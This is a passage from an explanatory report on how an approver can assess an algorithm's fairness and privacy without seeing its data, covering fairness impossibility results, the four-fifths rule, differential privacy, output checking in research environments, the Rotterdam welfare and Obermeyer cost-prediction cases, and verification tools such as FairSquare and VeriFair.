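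Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for scores. Their three conditions are a strict version of calibration, equal average scores in both groups among people for whom the outcome is true, and equal average scores in both groups among people for whom it is false. No method can meet all three unless the base rates are equal or the data allows perfect prediction. This applies to human judgment as much as to algorithms. For yes-or-no flags, the formula also allows an exception when a model never flags anyone wrongly. Such a model can have equal PPV, TPR and FPR across groups even if it misses some cases.

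Approvers will usually accept small gaps, which makes the conflict between fairness measures less severe. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites tests on 18 real-world datasets in which slightly looser requirements allowed many models to be approximately fair on several conflicting measures. But Kleinberg and colleagues proved that meeting all their fairness conditions very closely requires nearly equal base rates across groups or nearly perfect prediction.

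*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) gives a formula for how small the gaps in the two balance conditions can be. Suppose the base rates are 30 percentage points apart, the average score in each group matches its base rate, and scores differ from the true outcomes (counted as 0 or 1) by 0.3 on average. The weighted average of the two gaps must then be at least 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 points. An approver who demanded gaps below 5 points would reject every such model. With base rates 5 points apart, the minimum would be only 1.5 points. Bargh recommends comparing base rates before relying on demographic parity, and the advice also applies to any combination of measures. The data holder can release the base rates as totals if it has reliable outcome data.

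Editing the data until the base rates match is a less convincing solution. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a hiring study that did this by resampling. The result appeared fair on the usual measures, but a disparity of about 10% remained when measured with data from an audit study. Kusner and colleagues instead propose predicting only from factors that the protected attribute does not influence. The conflict then no longer matters, provided that the causal model is right.

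### A measured gap and unlawful discrimination

The size of a gap in selection rates neither proves nor rules out unlawful discrimination. The best-known numerical threshold is the US four-fifths rule, from federal guidelines on hiring issued in 1978. Under the rule, agencies generally treat a selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group that is below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) describes demographic parity as a stronger version of this rule.

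The rule was written for jobs, where selection benefits the person selected, and it can mislead elsewhere. The deduction rule selected 12% of women and 6% of men for audit. The ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 50%, far below the threshold. But if "selection" means escaping an audit, the rates are 88% and 94%. Their ratio is 94%, so the deduction rule passes easily.

The result also depends on whom the comparison includes. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 women and 200 of the 1,000 men claimed deductions, and that the rule selected 30% of the claimants in each group. The gap disappears when only claimants are compared. Whether that is the right comparison is a legal and moral question. It may be right if the tax office has good reason to examine deductions. But if the deductions are mostly for childcare costs, which women report more often, leaving everyone else out may hide the effect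 that the test should detect.

The counts in the tax example could not settle whether an adverse impact is justified. Under the 1978 guidelines, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), a hiring procedure with an adverse impact counts as discrimination unless the employer justifies it, and the employer must consider suitable alternatives. Parsons Behle & Latimer's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) gives the example of a job that requires lifting 100 pounds. The requirement may exclude more women than men, and is lawful only if the business needs it.

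The American rules are also changing. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of employment law. The dispute concerns disparate impact, the doctrine that a practice can be unlawful because of its effects even if nobody intended to discriminate. According to the National Law Review, the office wants plaintiffs to prove that a specific practice caused the disparity and to identify an equally effective alternative that causes less of it. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that the opinion lacks the force of law, so employers can still be liable.

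The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the guidelines, also planned to rescind them. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, that would leave other agencies free to keep applying the guidelines, the National Law Review reported. In July the Education Department dropped its own disparate impact rule for schools (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). By contrast, New York City requires an independent audit of automated hiring tools for disparate impact before their first use and every year afterwards (Cen and Alur, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024). An approver can still use 80% as a pass mark, but should defend it on its merits and not as settled law.

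### Who should choose the measure

The submitter should not choose the fairness measure, least of all after seeing the results. The developers of the tax model could truthfully report that its true positive rates and false discovery rates were equal across groups, and leave out that honest taxpayers in group A were four times as likely to face an audit.

There is a good case for letting the approver choose the fairness measure. The approver can hold every submitter to the same standard, set the measure before anyone runs the test, and check whether the data holder has the outcome data the measure requires. But the approver is not harmed by the algorithm's errors, and it may be tempted to choose demographic parity just because the data is easy to get.

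The people affected by a model's errors know more than an approver does about how much those errors harm them. Chouldechova shows that if a flag brings a fixed penalty, the average difference in penalty between innocent people in two groups is the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the size of the penalty. Suppose an audit takes up ten hours of a taxpayer's time, and a model wrongly flags 20% of honest taxpayers in group A and 5% in group B. Honest taxpayers then lose an average of two hours each in group A and half an hour in group B. An approver cannot get the ten-hour figure from the model's outputs. Dwork and colleagues likewise want the measure of similarity between people to be public and open to challenge, and expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) leaves the task to the people who set the policy and warns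 that it is not simple.

However, the people affected do not all want the same thing. If the approver requires equal false positive rates, the tax office could comply by wrongly flagging another 120 returns in group B, which would help nobody in group A. Or it could flag fewer returns in group A until that group's false positive rate fell to 5%. That would spare 75 honest taxpayers. But if the flags were no more reliable than before, the office would catch only 100 of the group's incorrect returns instead of 400, and other taxpayers would bear the cost.

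Representatives of the affected groups should say which errors do the most harm. Before the test, the approver should use their answer to set a fairness measure and a maximum gap between groups, in writing. When the groups disagree, the approver has to decide, then publish its reasons and the results on the measures it did not choose.

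## Privacy guarantees that hold for any dataset

A submitter can design a program so that no single record has much effect on its output, whatever the other records contain. A reviewer can confirm this privacy guarantee before the program runs, without seeing any data. The size of a model's fairness gap, by contrast, depends on who is in the data, so a reviewer who has only the code usually cannot predict it.

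### The definition of differential privacy

Two datasets are neighbours if they differ only in one person's data. A program M is ε-differentially private if the following holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

The probabilities come from random choices that M makes while it runs. The number ε (epsilon) sets the limit, and smaller values give stronger protection. At ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so no output can be more than 1.65 times as likely with a patient's record as without it. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the patient was in the data could be at most 62% sure after seeing the output. At ε = 10, that maximum is above 99.99%, so the guarantee is very weak.

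Because the condition must hold for every pair, it covers the hospital's real records, next year's records and any that someone might invent. The reviewer therefore does not need to know which records the hospital has. The condition holds even if the recipient already knows everything about all the other patients, and no later analysis of the output can weaken it.

A looser version adds a small number δ (delta) to the right-hand side. Gilbert and McMillan (2018) suggest a δ of around 10⁻⁸ in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*. δ has to be tiny because a program could publish the entire database with probability δ and still meet the definition, as de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy*.

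Differential privacy does not prevent harm from what the data shows about people in general. The US standards institute NIST explains in its 2023 draft guidelines that any privacy harm from a differentially private analysis could also have happened to someone who had not contributed data. A map of likely drug dealing in Colombia, even with noise added for privacy, could still bring heavier policing to the districts on it.

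### A count with noise

Suppose a researcher asks how many of a hospital's patients returned within a month. Adding or removing one patient changes the count by at most 1, and this largest possible change is called the query's sensitivity. The standard method adds to the count a random number from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero. The distribution's scale is the sensitivity divided by ε, here 1/ε.

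If the true count is k with a certain patient and k − 1 without, the probability density of publishing a value z is proportional to e^(−ε|z − k|) with the patient and e^(−ε|z − k + 1|) without. The distances |z − k| and |z − k + 1| differ by at most 1, so the densities differ by at most a factor of e^ε. This holds for any k, so the reviewer does not need the records.

At ε = 0.5, the noise has a scale of 2 and a standard deviation of √2 × 2, or about 2.8. The published count will be within 6 of the truth 95% of the time. For a group of 2,000 patients, that is an error of at most 0.3%, but a group of 20 could appear as anything from 14 to 26.

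Adding noise during training can also make the procedure differentially private. The guarantee covers every model the procedure could produce, so an approver can rely on it before the model exists. However, Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) write in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* that a strict privacy limit often makes a large model's predictions too imprecise, so developers choose a looser one.

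### What the reviewer still has to verify

A submitter can get the sensitivity wrong. A patient with ten admissions can change a count of admissions by 10, so noise that gives ε = 0.5 for a single admission gives that patient the weaker guarantee of ε = 5. One patient can change a total of treatment costs by any amount unless the program caps each patient's costs, and the cap must not come from the data. If the program uses the highest cost in the file as the cap, a patient with very high costs changes the cap, and the guarantee fails.

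The reviewer must also consider earlier queries, because privacy losses add up. Twenty queries at ε = 0.5 together guarantee only ε = 10, although more careful accounting can lower the total for a long series. If someone could request the same count 100 times with fresh noise each time, the average would have a standard deviation of only 0.28 and would practically reveal the true count. The data holder must set a total privacy budget for the dataset, record how much all submitters have used, and refuse further queries once the budget is used up. An OPAL repository could do this with the log it already keeps.

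Errors in code can also break a privacy guarantee. Computers store most fractions only approximately, and the resulting rounding errors in the noise can expose the data it is meant to hide. De Medeiros and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, wrote noise generators that avoid such fractions and proved them correct in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Amazon Web Services uses these generators. However, even a correct generator does not ensure privacy if the program around it declares the wrong sensitivity. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) report that most violations arise in that surrounding code. They audited 12 open-source libraries and found 13 violations. NIST's draft strongly recommends well-tested libraries over custom code. That is still good advice, but a reviewer should ask who tested the library and which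 version the program uses.

Even a flawless program needs a value for ε. Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has set one, so the approver has to choose the value and defend the choice.

### What software can prove or test

No software can decide for every program whether it is differentially private. *Deciding Differential Privacy for Programs with Finite Inputs and Outputs* (2019) proves this even for programs with a single yes-or-no input and a single yes-or-no output. Bun, Gaboardi and Glinskih studied programs that work only with finite data in *The Complexity of Verifying Boolean Programs as Differentially Private* (2023). Software can always decide the question for these programs, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast for all of them.

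An approver can accept only programs that are easy to prove private, so it does not need a checker that is right about every program. OpenDP and Tumult Analytics, for instance, restrict programmers to vetted steps and track sensitivity from one step to the next. An approver that accepts only programs built this way will reject some that are in fact private. This protects patients but burdens submitters, and Cebere and colleagues warn that moving an existing system to such a framework often means rewriting much of it.

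If the submitter keeps the code secret, the approver might run the program many times and study the outputs. Gilbert and McMillan proved that this can never establish the strict version of differential privacy when the tester knows nothing else about the program. An output that occurs only if a certain person is in the data might be so rare that it never appears in the test. The looser version, which has a parameter δ, tolerates very rare outputs, so testing is possible in principle, but it takes about 1/δ² runs on each dataset, or 10¹⁶ runs when δ = 10⁻⁸. Gilbert and McMillan also showed that an attacker can quickly break any guarantee that a tester can quickly verify.

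Tests can still expose a false privacy claim. An auditor runs the program many times on two datasets that differ by one person's record and guesses from each output whether that record was included. Under the strict definition, the rate of correct detections can be at most e^ε times the rate of false alarms. At ε = 0.5, an auditor with 5% false alarms can detect the person at most 8.2% of the time. If the true detection rate is 20%, the claim is wrong, because the real ε is at least ln(0.20 / 0.05), or about 1.4.

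An audit that finds no violation never proves that an algorithm is private, according to *Practical Auditing of Differentially Private Graph Release Mechanisms* (2026). Audits can also overstate their findings. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) criticises audits that chose the cut-off with the most striking result and then reported that result from the same outputs without correcting for that choice. In one recalculation, a valid method reduced the lower bound on ε by 74% where the theoretical value was 1, and by 12% where it was 10.

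Cebere and colleagues built a tool that suits an approver who has the code but no records. It runs the program on one dataset and stores the noisy answers, then runs it on a neighbouring dataset and feeds in the stored answers. If steps that should not depend on the data still differ between the runs, information has leaked without being protected by the noise. The tool also compares the declared sensitivity with the change it measures. These checks work on invented datasets, but they find only the errors that those datasets trigger.

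### Checking each output before release

Most research environments instead rely on staff to inspect each result before it leaves. Two people typically do this, according to SACRO's *Consensus Statement on the use of Automation when Checking the Disclosure Risk* (2023). Checking one output should take minutes, but researchers at some facilities wait ten days because there are so many requests.

Staff check some kinds of results more closely than others. Ritchie, Tilbrook and colleagues describe the usual division in *Machine learning models in trusted research environments*. Regression coefficients are "safe statistics", which need only minimal checks because in practice they do not reveal individual records. Frequency tables are "unsafe", so staff check each one, often against a minimum group size.

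A common rule is to withhold any figure based on fewer than five people. DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022) notes that this rule does not provide differential privacy at any finite ε. Suppose four patients on a ward have a certain diagnosis, and a fifth may have it. The table will show a 5 if the fifth patient has it and a blank otherwise, so anyone who knows about the other four can tell whether the fifth has it. Two tables that are harmless separately can also reveal a diagnosis when combined. If one reports 12 diabetics on the ward and another, which leaves out the only patient over 90, reports 11, that patient has diabetes.

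Output checking relies on judgment about what recipients are likely to know, but it lets researchers have exact figures. A pass applies only to the output that was checked. An outside approver also has to trust the data holder's staff, because the check happens after the algorithm runs and may require access to the records.

### Why trained models are harder to check

A checker can read the hundred coefficients that a large regression might have, but no human can read the file of a trained model, which may hold millions of numbers. Some types of model, such as nearest-neighbour models, contain the training records themselves. Staff can laboriously confirm that no branch of a single decision tree ends in one patient, but in a forest of such trees, a combination of branches from different trees may still single someone out.

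Ritchie and colleagues add that nobody has settled what counts as disclosure from a model. A doctor who treated the patient may recognise an unusual tumour even in a blurred reconstruction of a scan. Learning that a person was in the training data can also reveal private information, such as a diagnosis if the model was trained only on cancer patients.

DARE UK's recommendations came from GRAIMatter, a project on releasing trained models from research environments. Its researchers had earlier interviewed staff at 14 British and 6 foreign environments and found that none had a mature process for checking models. They also found no known data breach from a trained model, which they attributed to the practice being so new. *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) notes that if environments refuse to release any models, other scientists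 cannot reproduce the results. Other hospitals also could not use the readmission model.

### The GRAIMatter recommendations

Before the project starts, the developers of the readmission model would agree with the research environment on how to release the model. They could export it once it has passed tests, or put it on a server that limits who can query it and how often. The ethics and data governance committees would review the plan, and the data's controller would agree on how much risk is acceptable. Staff would set aside some records that the developers never see. Everyone involved, including committee members, would need training, and the developers should expect to pay for the extra checks.

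During the project, the developers would use differential privacy or aggregated data if their type of model tends to store or memorise records. They could also use "safe wrappers", versions of familiar software that warn about risky settings and write a report for the checkers. When differentially private training needs a random seed, the number from which a computer generates its noise, staff should choose it, because a developer could use it to recreate the noise.

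Before release, staff would read the training code and compare the sizes of the model file and the training data, since a model file nearly as large as the data might contain it. They would also simulate attacks, comparing how the model responds to training records and to records set aside from training. DARE UK warns against judging these simulations by averages alone, because a model can be harmless for most patients and still expose a few. The set-aside records would also suit a fairness test, since the model has not learned from them.

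After release, a public register would list the model, and its licence would restrict what it could be used for and forbid attempts to extract personal data. If the tests were not reassuring enough, the developers would have to limit queries and let an outsider test those limits. However, the project's legal and ethics team, Kerasidou, Malone and colleagues (2023), conclude in *Machine learning models, trusted research environments and UK health data* that a trained model may count as personal data, and that it is unclear who is responsible if it leaks after release.

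### Semi-automated checking and the guidance in 2026

SACRO, another British project, dealt with the workload. Under its consensus statement of October 2023, software checks each output first and people make the decision. The software applies fixed rules and does not need AI. Each environment decides how cautious to be and how many human checkers to keep. It should test the software on varied data before adopting it, and monitor the mistakes of both people and software. This monitoring matters because the project expects environments to use fewer checkers for low-risk outputs.

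SACRO also extended and simplified GRAIMatter's tools. According to the guidance page *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a network called SDC-REBOOT now coordinates further work, and the advice is expected to keep changing. NIST published the final version of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues) in March 2025.

In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, published draft guidelines on anonymisation that also cover AI models. Under the draft, data is anonymous only if every individual's chance of being re-identified is insignificant. Brännvall and colleagues point out that the Board asks organisations to document their tests but does not explain how to design one, and that the draft never mentions differential privacy. This matters for the European Health Data Space, where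 access bodies will have to review every download to ensure that only non-personal data leaves.

Brännvall and colleagues worry mainly that a failed attack may only show that the test was weak. If a test wrongly flags one record in a thousand, it will flag about one of 1,000 training records even when nothing leaks, so a few real exposures would not stand out. They want testers to try their methods first on cases with known leakage and to state how much a method could miss. Findata, the Finnish authority for reusing health data, relies heavily on a questionnaire about how the model was built, which is cheaper than testing but does not measure leakage.

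The argument for differential privacy is strongest for a model that the recipient can copy, because nobody can recall it when a better attack appears. A test covers only the attacks the tester tried, whereas differential privacy also limits attacks nobody has invented yet. If the accuracy loss is tolerable, an approver should prefer differential privacy for such a release.

### The conflict with fairness

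Both kinds of protection can hide data on the people who matter most in a fairness test. Suppose the readmission model misses 200 of the 2,000 returning patients in the majority (10%) and 4 of the 20 in a minority (20%). Under the rule of five, staff would withhold the count of 4, so an outside approver could not calculate the minority's miss rate.

Noise at ε = 0.5 would barely affect the majority's rate, which would usually come out between 9.7% and 10.3%. The minority's 4 cases could appear as anything from −2 to 10, or up to 50% of the group. Four cases out of 20 are already weak evidence, and noise makes them weaker. To get within one patient of the truth 95% of the time, the approver would need an ε of about 3. At that ε, someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a patient was in the data could become up to 95% sure. But small groups may need more noise because their members stand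 out, as Gary Howarth, who co-wrote the guidelines, said in NIST's announcement of the final version.

Noise during training can also make a model less accurate for minorities. In NIST's draft, models trained on US census data to predict people's type of housing were much more accurate for the majority race than for all other races combined at every ε tested. NIST attributes this gap to the noise, which affects small groups more. But the comparison does not show how much of the gap would have existed without noise. The ε values tested, up to about 0.1, were also far stricter than the values around 1 that NIST describes as common.

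An approver can reduce the conflict by pooling several years of records, which makes small groups larger. Merging several minorities into one group does the same, but may hide the minority that fares worst. The data holder can instead calculate exact rates on its own machines and report only whether the gap is below the agreed maximum. Making that answer differentially private still uses some of the privacy budget, but the answer reveals much less than a table of counts. The approver should reserve part of the budget for the fairness test before other queries use it up.

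## What can be shown from the algorithm alone

A fairness test on real records uses up some of the privacy budget or the data holder's time, so it makes sense to check first what can be learned from the algorithm alone. An approver without the records may still have the code, the submitter's documentation and a copy of the program to run on invented records. Reading the code and documentation can reveal a badly chosen input or target, and software can prove some properties for every possible record. But nobody can prove that a useful rule treats two groups equally without assuming something about the people in them.

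### Inputs and proxies

The first thing to check is the list of columns the algorithm reads. It may include protected attributes, or proxies that carry information about them, such as a postcode, which can suggest someone's ethnicity.

The consulting firm Accenture built a model for Rotterdam that scored welfare recipients for their risk of fraud. The city used it from about 2018 to 2021 and investigated roughly the 10% with the highest scores. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports later tested the model on anonymised records. They found that the profiles it scored as highest risk included non-Dutch mothers with money problems, especially those who were young and spoke little Dutch.

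The city could have seen these biases before it used the model, argue van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*. Their evidence is a list of the model's 315 variables that a city alderman released in 2021. It gives each variable's importance on a scale where age, the most important, is 100. These are some of the entries:

| Variable | Relative importance | Removed in 2021? |
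|---|---|---|
| Age | 100 | No |
| Days since the city set a language requirement | 15.15 | Yes |
| Length of current relationship | 12.44 | No |
| Mother's age at first childbirth | 11.17 | No |
| Number of children | 10.85 | No |
| Sex (woman or not) | 9.90 | Yes |
| Spoken Dutch | 3.84 | Yes |

After the column for sex was removed, the model still had information about sex from the column for age at first childbirth, which has values only for mothers. That column had mattered more than the one for sex.

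Van Schie and colleagues connect these variables to decades of Dutch debate about migrants, single mothers and who deserves welfare. They recommend examining an algorithm's categories in light of the history of the institution that will use it. They say this is easy to do before launch, when tests like the journalists' are often difficult.

However, they knew what to look for because the journalists had already published their results. The importance figures also show how much a variable matters but not whether it raises or lowers the score, so the list cannot prove that having children counted against anyone. And if an approver rejected every model with a suspicious column, hardly any welfare model would pass. Still, the list gave the city good reason to demand an explanation for each suspicious column before the model scored anyone.

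A reviewer should also check for missing columns. Rotterdam's list did not include how much welfare a person received or whether they were entitled to it, an odd omission for a model meant to find welfare fraud. Several variables that raised the score recorded legitimate reasons for missing appointments or work, such as illness or caring for relatives. No reader could have learned from the list that the model was hardly more accurate than picking people at random, which the journalists reported from the city's own audit documents.

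### The target

The target is the quantity a model learns to predict. It is often a stand-in for something nobody recorded, and a reviewer should ask whether it is an equally good stand-in for every group.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a commercial program that many US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The program did not use race. It predicted what each patient's care would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that qualified patients for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients.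 Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing this disparity would raise the Black share of patients who qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Anyone who knew that the program predicted costs could have asked whether costs reflect need equally well for Black and white patients, though measuring the size of the problem required records of both costs and illnesses. An ordinary fairness test might have missed the problem, because the program predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Reading an algorithm can therefore help people question whether it predicts the right thing, which a test of its accuracy at predicting that thing does not check.

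Before the national rollout of their Crime Anticipation System in 2017, the Dutch police removed a suspicious input, the percentage of residents with a non-Western migration background. The system, which predicts where crime will occur, had used this input during testing. But it still learns from past police reports, and van Schie and colleagues point out that human biases heavily influence those reports.

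The readmission model has a similar weakness if its target is "returned to this hospital within a month". Patients who went to another hospital, or who needed to return but could not afford the journey, would count as successes. A reviewer can see this from the documentation and ask the submitter which groups it is likely to affect.

### Thresholds and missing values

A threshold determines who is harmed by a model's mistakes. Rotterdam investigated a fixed share of welfare recipients instead of everyone above a fixed level of risk. If fraud had fallen by half, the city would still have investigated just as many people, and more of them would have been innocent.

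Reviewers can easily overlook how a program handles missing values, because the code for it may be a single line. Men and childless women have no age at first childbirth, so a program that uses this age has to enter something for them. If it enters 0, a model that associates early motherhood with fraud may treat them as extremely young mothers. If it enters the average, they will look unremarkable. A hospital program that replaces a missing blood test with the average result may make patients who rarely see a doctor look healthier than they are. Programs also commonly delete incomplete records before training, so the model learns less about these patients. A reviewer can find all of these choices in the code, but needs data to know how many people they affect in each group.

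### Whether anyone can explain the model

These checks are easy for a short rule. For a large model, the submitter may have to supply an explanation, and the reviewer should ask which records the explanation holds for.

One common method trains a simple model to imitate the complex one on a set of example records. The two models may give different results for people outside that set, so the simple one could ignore a person's neighbourhood while the real one uses it. Another method, based on Shapley values, gives each column a share of the responsibility for a result. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that these shares depend heavily on how the analyst sets up the calculation and can be misleading when columns are correlated.

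The survey also describes explanations that hold for every possible record. Software can convert a forest of decision trees into a single tree that always gives the same answer as the forest, although finding the smallest such tree is a hard computational problem. Software can also look for an abductive explanation, a set of facts about a person that guarantees the result whatever the rest of the record contains. If "three children and no Dutch certificate" were enough for a high fraud score, a reviewer could object without seeing any real records.

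The approver can avoid much of this work by asking for a readable model. According to the survey, many prediction tasks have a large number of models that are about equally accurate but differ in structure and fairness. A submitter who insists on an opaque model should therefore show that the readable ones are worse. Some tasks need a complex model, and for those the approver has to rely on tests and proofs.

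### Proofs that cover every record

Software can prove that changing only a person's sex never changes a model's result. It runs two copies of the model on records that differ only in sex and searches for a pair with different results. If the search covers all possible records and finds no such pair, the property holds for any dataset.

Fairify, a tool from 2023, either certifies that a neural network is fair or returns a counterexample, according to *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025). That paper criticises such tools for treating all counterexamples alike. A reviewer who receives one cannot tell whether it is a rare case or part of a pattern that affects thousands of people. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) used Fairify to certify neural networks over the entire input space before they were trained on any data. Training changes a network, so the finished model needs a new proof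 or a training method that preserves the property.

Changing the sex in each record of a test file and counting how many results change is much easier than a full proof, but it covers only the people in the file. Full proofs are still limited to small models. The 2026 survey reports that some exact methods reach their limits at a few thousand artificial neurons, and that a large gap remains between the networks that software can fully verify and those in use.

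Even a complete proof of this kind may not show that a rule is fair. A rule that never reads sex passes automatically, and the red-car insurer in Kusner and colleagues' example would pass the same test for race. The approver has to compare groups to find that sort of unfairness.

### Why no group comparison holds for every dataset

Zhang and colleagues point out that no useful model is fair on every possible input, and the proof is short. Suppose a rule ignores sex, selects people with record x and rejects people with record y. In a population where every woman has record x and every man has record y, its fairness gap is 100 percentage points.

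The argument also works if the rule uses sex as an input. Suppose the rule would select women with some records and reject women with others. Then the gap is 100 points in a dataset where all the men have the same record and all the women have a record that gets the opposite result. The same works with the sexes swapped. The only remaining case is a rule that selects everyone of one sex and no one of the other, and its gap is always 100 points.

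Other fairness measures have the same problem. The gap of 100 points is also a gap in true positive rates if the outcome is true for everyone in the imagined population, or in false positive rates if the outcome is false for everyone. Only a rule that gives everyone the same answer has equal selection rates in every population. An approver therefore cannot get a group fairness guarantee that holds for every dataset, as the guarantee of differential privacy does.

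The population in the proof is absurd, and an approver may reasonably rule it out, but doing so takes some knowledge of the real population. For a rule that doesn't read sex, the gap in selection rates cannot exceed the total variation distance between women's and men's records. That distance is the largest difference between the two groups in the share of people who fit any description that leaves out sex, such as "under 30 with two children". If no such description were more than 5 percentage points more common in one group, the gap could not exceed 5 points. With hundreds of columns, however, some description usually separates women from men quite well, so the limit is too loose to be useful. Zhang and colleagues calculate other limits from a model's parameters and aggregate facts about the population.

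### One rule and two populations

An approver usually needs a population model, an assumed probability distribution over people that is used in place of real records. The verdict can depend entirely on which distribution is assumed.

Consider a public lender that approves a home loan if the applicant earns at least 30,000 euros a year. Half of the applicants are women. Assume that incomes in each group follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8,000 euros. The share of a group that the rule approves is then:

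Φ((average income − 30,000) / 8,000)

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Here are the results under two population models:

| | Average income, women | Average income, men | Women approved | Men approved | Women's rate as a share of men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | €34,000 | €34,000 | 69% | 69% | 100% |
| Model 2 | €30,000 | €38,000 | 50% | 84% | 59% |

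If the approver requires women's approval rate to be at least 80% of men's, the rule passes under the first model and clearly fails under the second. But the average income of all applicants is 34,000 euros in both models, and the overall approval rates are 69% and 67%. Someone who saw only these overall figures could hardly tell which model matched the real population.

Small errors in the population model can also change the verdict. If men earned 3,000 euros more than women on average, with the overall average still at 34,000, the ratio would be 83% and the rule would pass. If they earned 4,000 euros more, the ratio would be 77% and the rule would fail.

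### How FairSquare proves a rule fair or unfair

The loan rule has one input and needs one formula. Real models combine many inputs, and FairSquare was the first tool to calculate their fairness gaps automatically. *Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) explains FairSquare with a hiring rule that uses a college's rank (lower is better) and years of work experience. The rule does not use ethnicity. It hires anyone who attended a top-five college or whose years of experience exceed their college's rank minus 5.

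1. The user enters the rule and a population model, both written as short programs. In this population model, about 16% of applicants belong to a minority. The average college rank is 30 for the minority and 25 for everyone else, and the average experience is 10 years for both. The user also enters a fairness condition, here that the minority's hiring rate must be more than 90% of the majority's.
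2. FairSquare treats each possible applicant as a point in a space with three dimensions: ethnicity, college rank and experience. The majority applicants whom the rule hires fill a region of this space. The probability of drawing such an applicant is the region's weighted volume, in which common kinds of applicant count for more than rare ones. Mathematically, this is the integral of the probability density over the region.
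3. The region has slanted edges, which make the integral hard to calculate, so FairSquare fills it with boxes that do not overlap. One box could contain all majority applicants with a college rank below 15 and at least 10 years of experience, because the rule hires all of them. The weighted volume of a box is a simple product: 84% of applicants belong to the majority, 16% of those have such a rank and 50% have the experience, which gives 6.7%.
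4. More boxes bring the total closer to the true value of 15.6% but never above it, so the total is always a lower bound. Filling the rest of the space in the same way gives an upper bound.
5. FairSquare does the same for the minority and combines the results into bounds on the ratio of hiring rates. It reports "fair" when the lower bound rises above 90% and "unfair" when the upper bound falls below it. Otherwise it keeps adding boxes until it runs out of time.

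The verdict is "unfair". With these numbers, the rule hires about 19% of majority applicants but only 9% of minority applicants, because they tend to come from lower-ranked colleges.

Albarghouthi and colleagues then changed the rule so that each year of experience counted five times as much, and FairSquare proved the new version fair. The new rule hires about 87% of majority applicants and 82% of minority applicants, so it satisfies the condition largely by hiring almost everyone. No employer with a limited number of jobs could accept that. A proof covers only the condition the user entered, so the approver also has to check that the rule still serves its purpose.

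An approver can check the result without trusting the submitter. Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2016) point out in *Fairness as a Program Property* that the boxes can serve as a certificate. Anyone can check that the boxes lie inside the region and add up their volumes.

### The 39 problems

In the main experiment of *FairSquare* (2017), Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues trained 11 small models on a well-known income dataset to predict who earns more than $50,000. They imagined an employer using these predictions to set salaries, and counted a model as fair if women's chance of a high salary was more than 85% of men's. They added versions of two of the models modified to favour women, then tested all 13 against three population models derived from the same dataset, giving 39 problems. The FairSquare tool had 900 seconds to calculate volumes for each problem. It solved 32, proving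 21 fair and 11 unfair.

None of the decision trees used a person's sex as an input. In the simplest population model, every characteristic was independent of every other, so the trees could not treat women and men differently, and all of them passed. The other two population models included correlations between characteristics, and several of the same trees failed. An approver who had checked only whether the trees used sex would have approved them all.

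One of the failing trees was modified to give women a 15% chance of having a low-salary decision reversed. The modified tree passed under all three population models, and its accuracy fell only from 79% to 76%. A ban on using sex as an input would have allowed the original tree and excluded the one that met the fairness condition. Whether an employer may lawfully favour women in this way is a separate question.

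These models were tiny. The largest neural networks had three inputs and two neurons in their hidden layer, and FairSquare could not solve any of the problems that used them. The population models also came from real records, so someone needed access to data before the proof could begin.

### Sampling instead of exact volumes

*Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama, 2019) describes VeriFair, which replaces the volume calculation with a very large simulation. VeriFair draws imaginary people from the population model, runs the rule on each of them and counts how many the rule selects in each group. It only needs to be able to run the code, so a submitter could keep the code secret.

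The difficulty is knowing when to stop. For a number of draws n fixed in advance, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the observed rate is off by more than ε:

P(|observed rate − true rate| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

The number of draws VeriFair needs is not known in advance, so it checks the result after each draw and stops as soon as the answer is clear. Repeated checking makes a misleading result more likely, so the standard formula no longer applies. VeriFair uses an adaptive version that remains valid however often it checks. After 100,000 draws, with a permitted error probability of 5 in 100 billion for each group, the adaptive formula gives a margin of 1.3 percentage points, slightly wider than the standard formula's 1.1.

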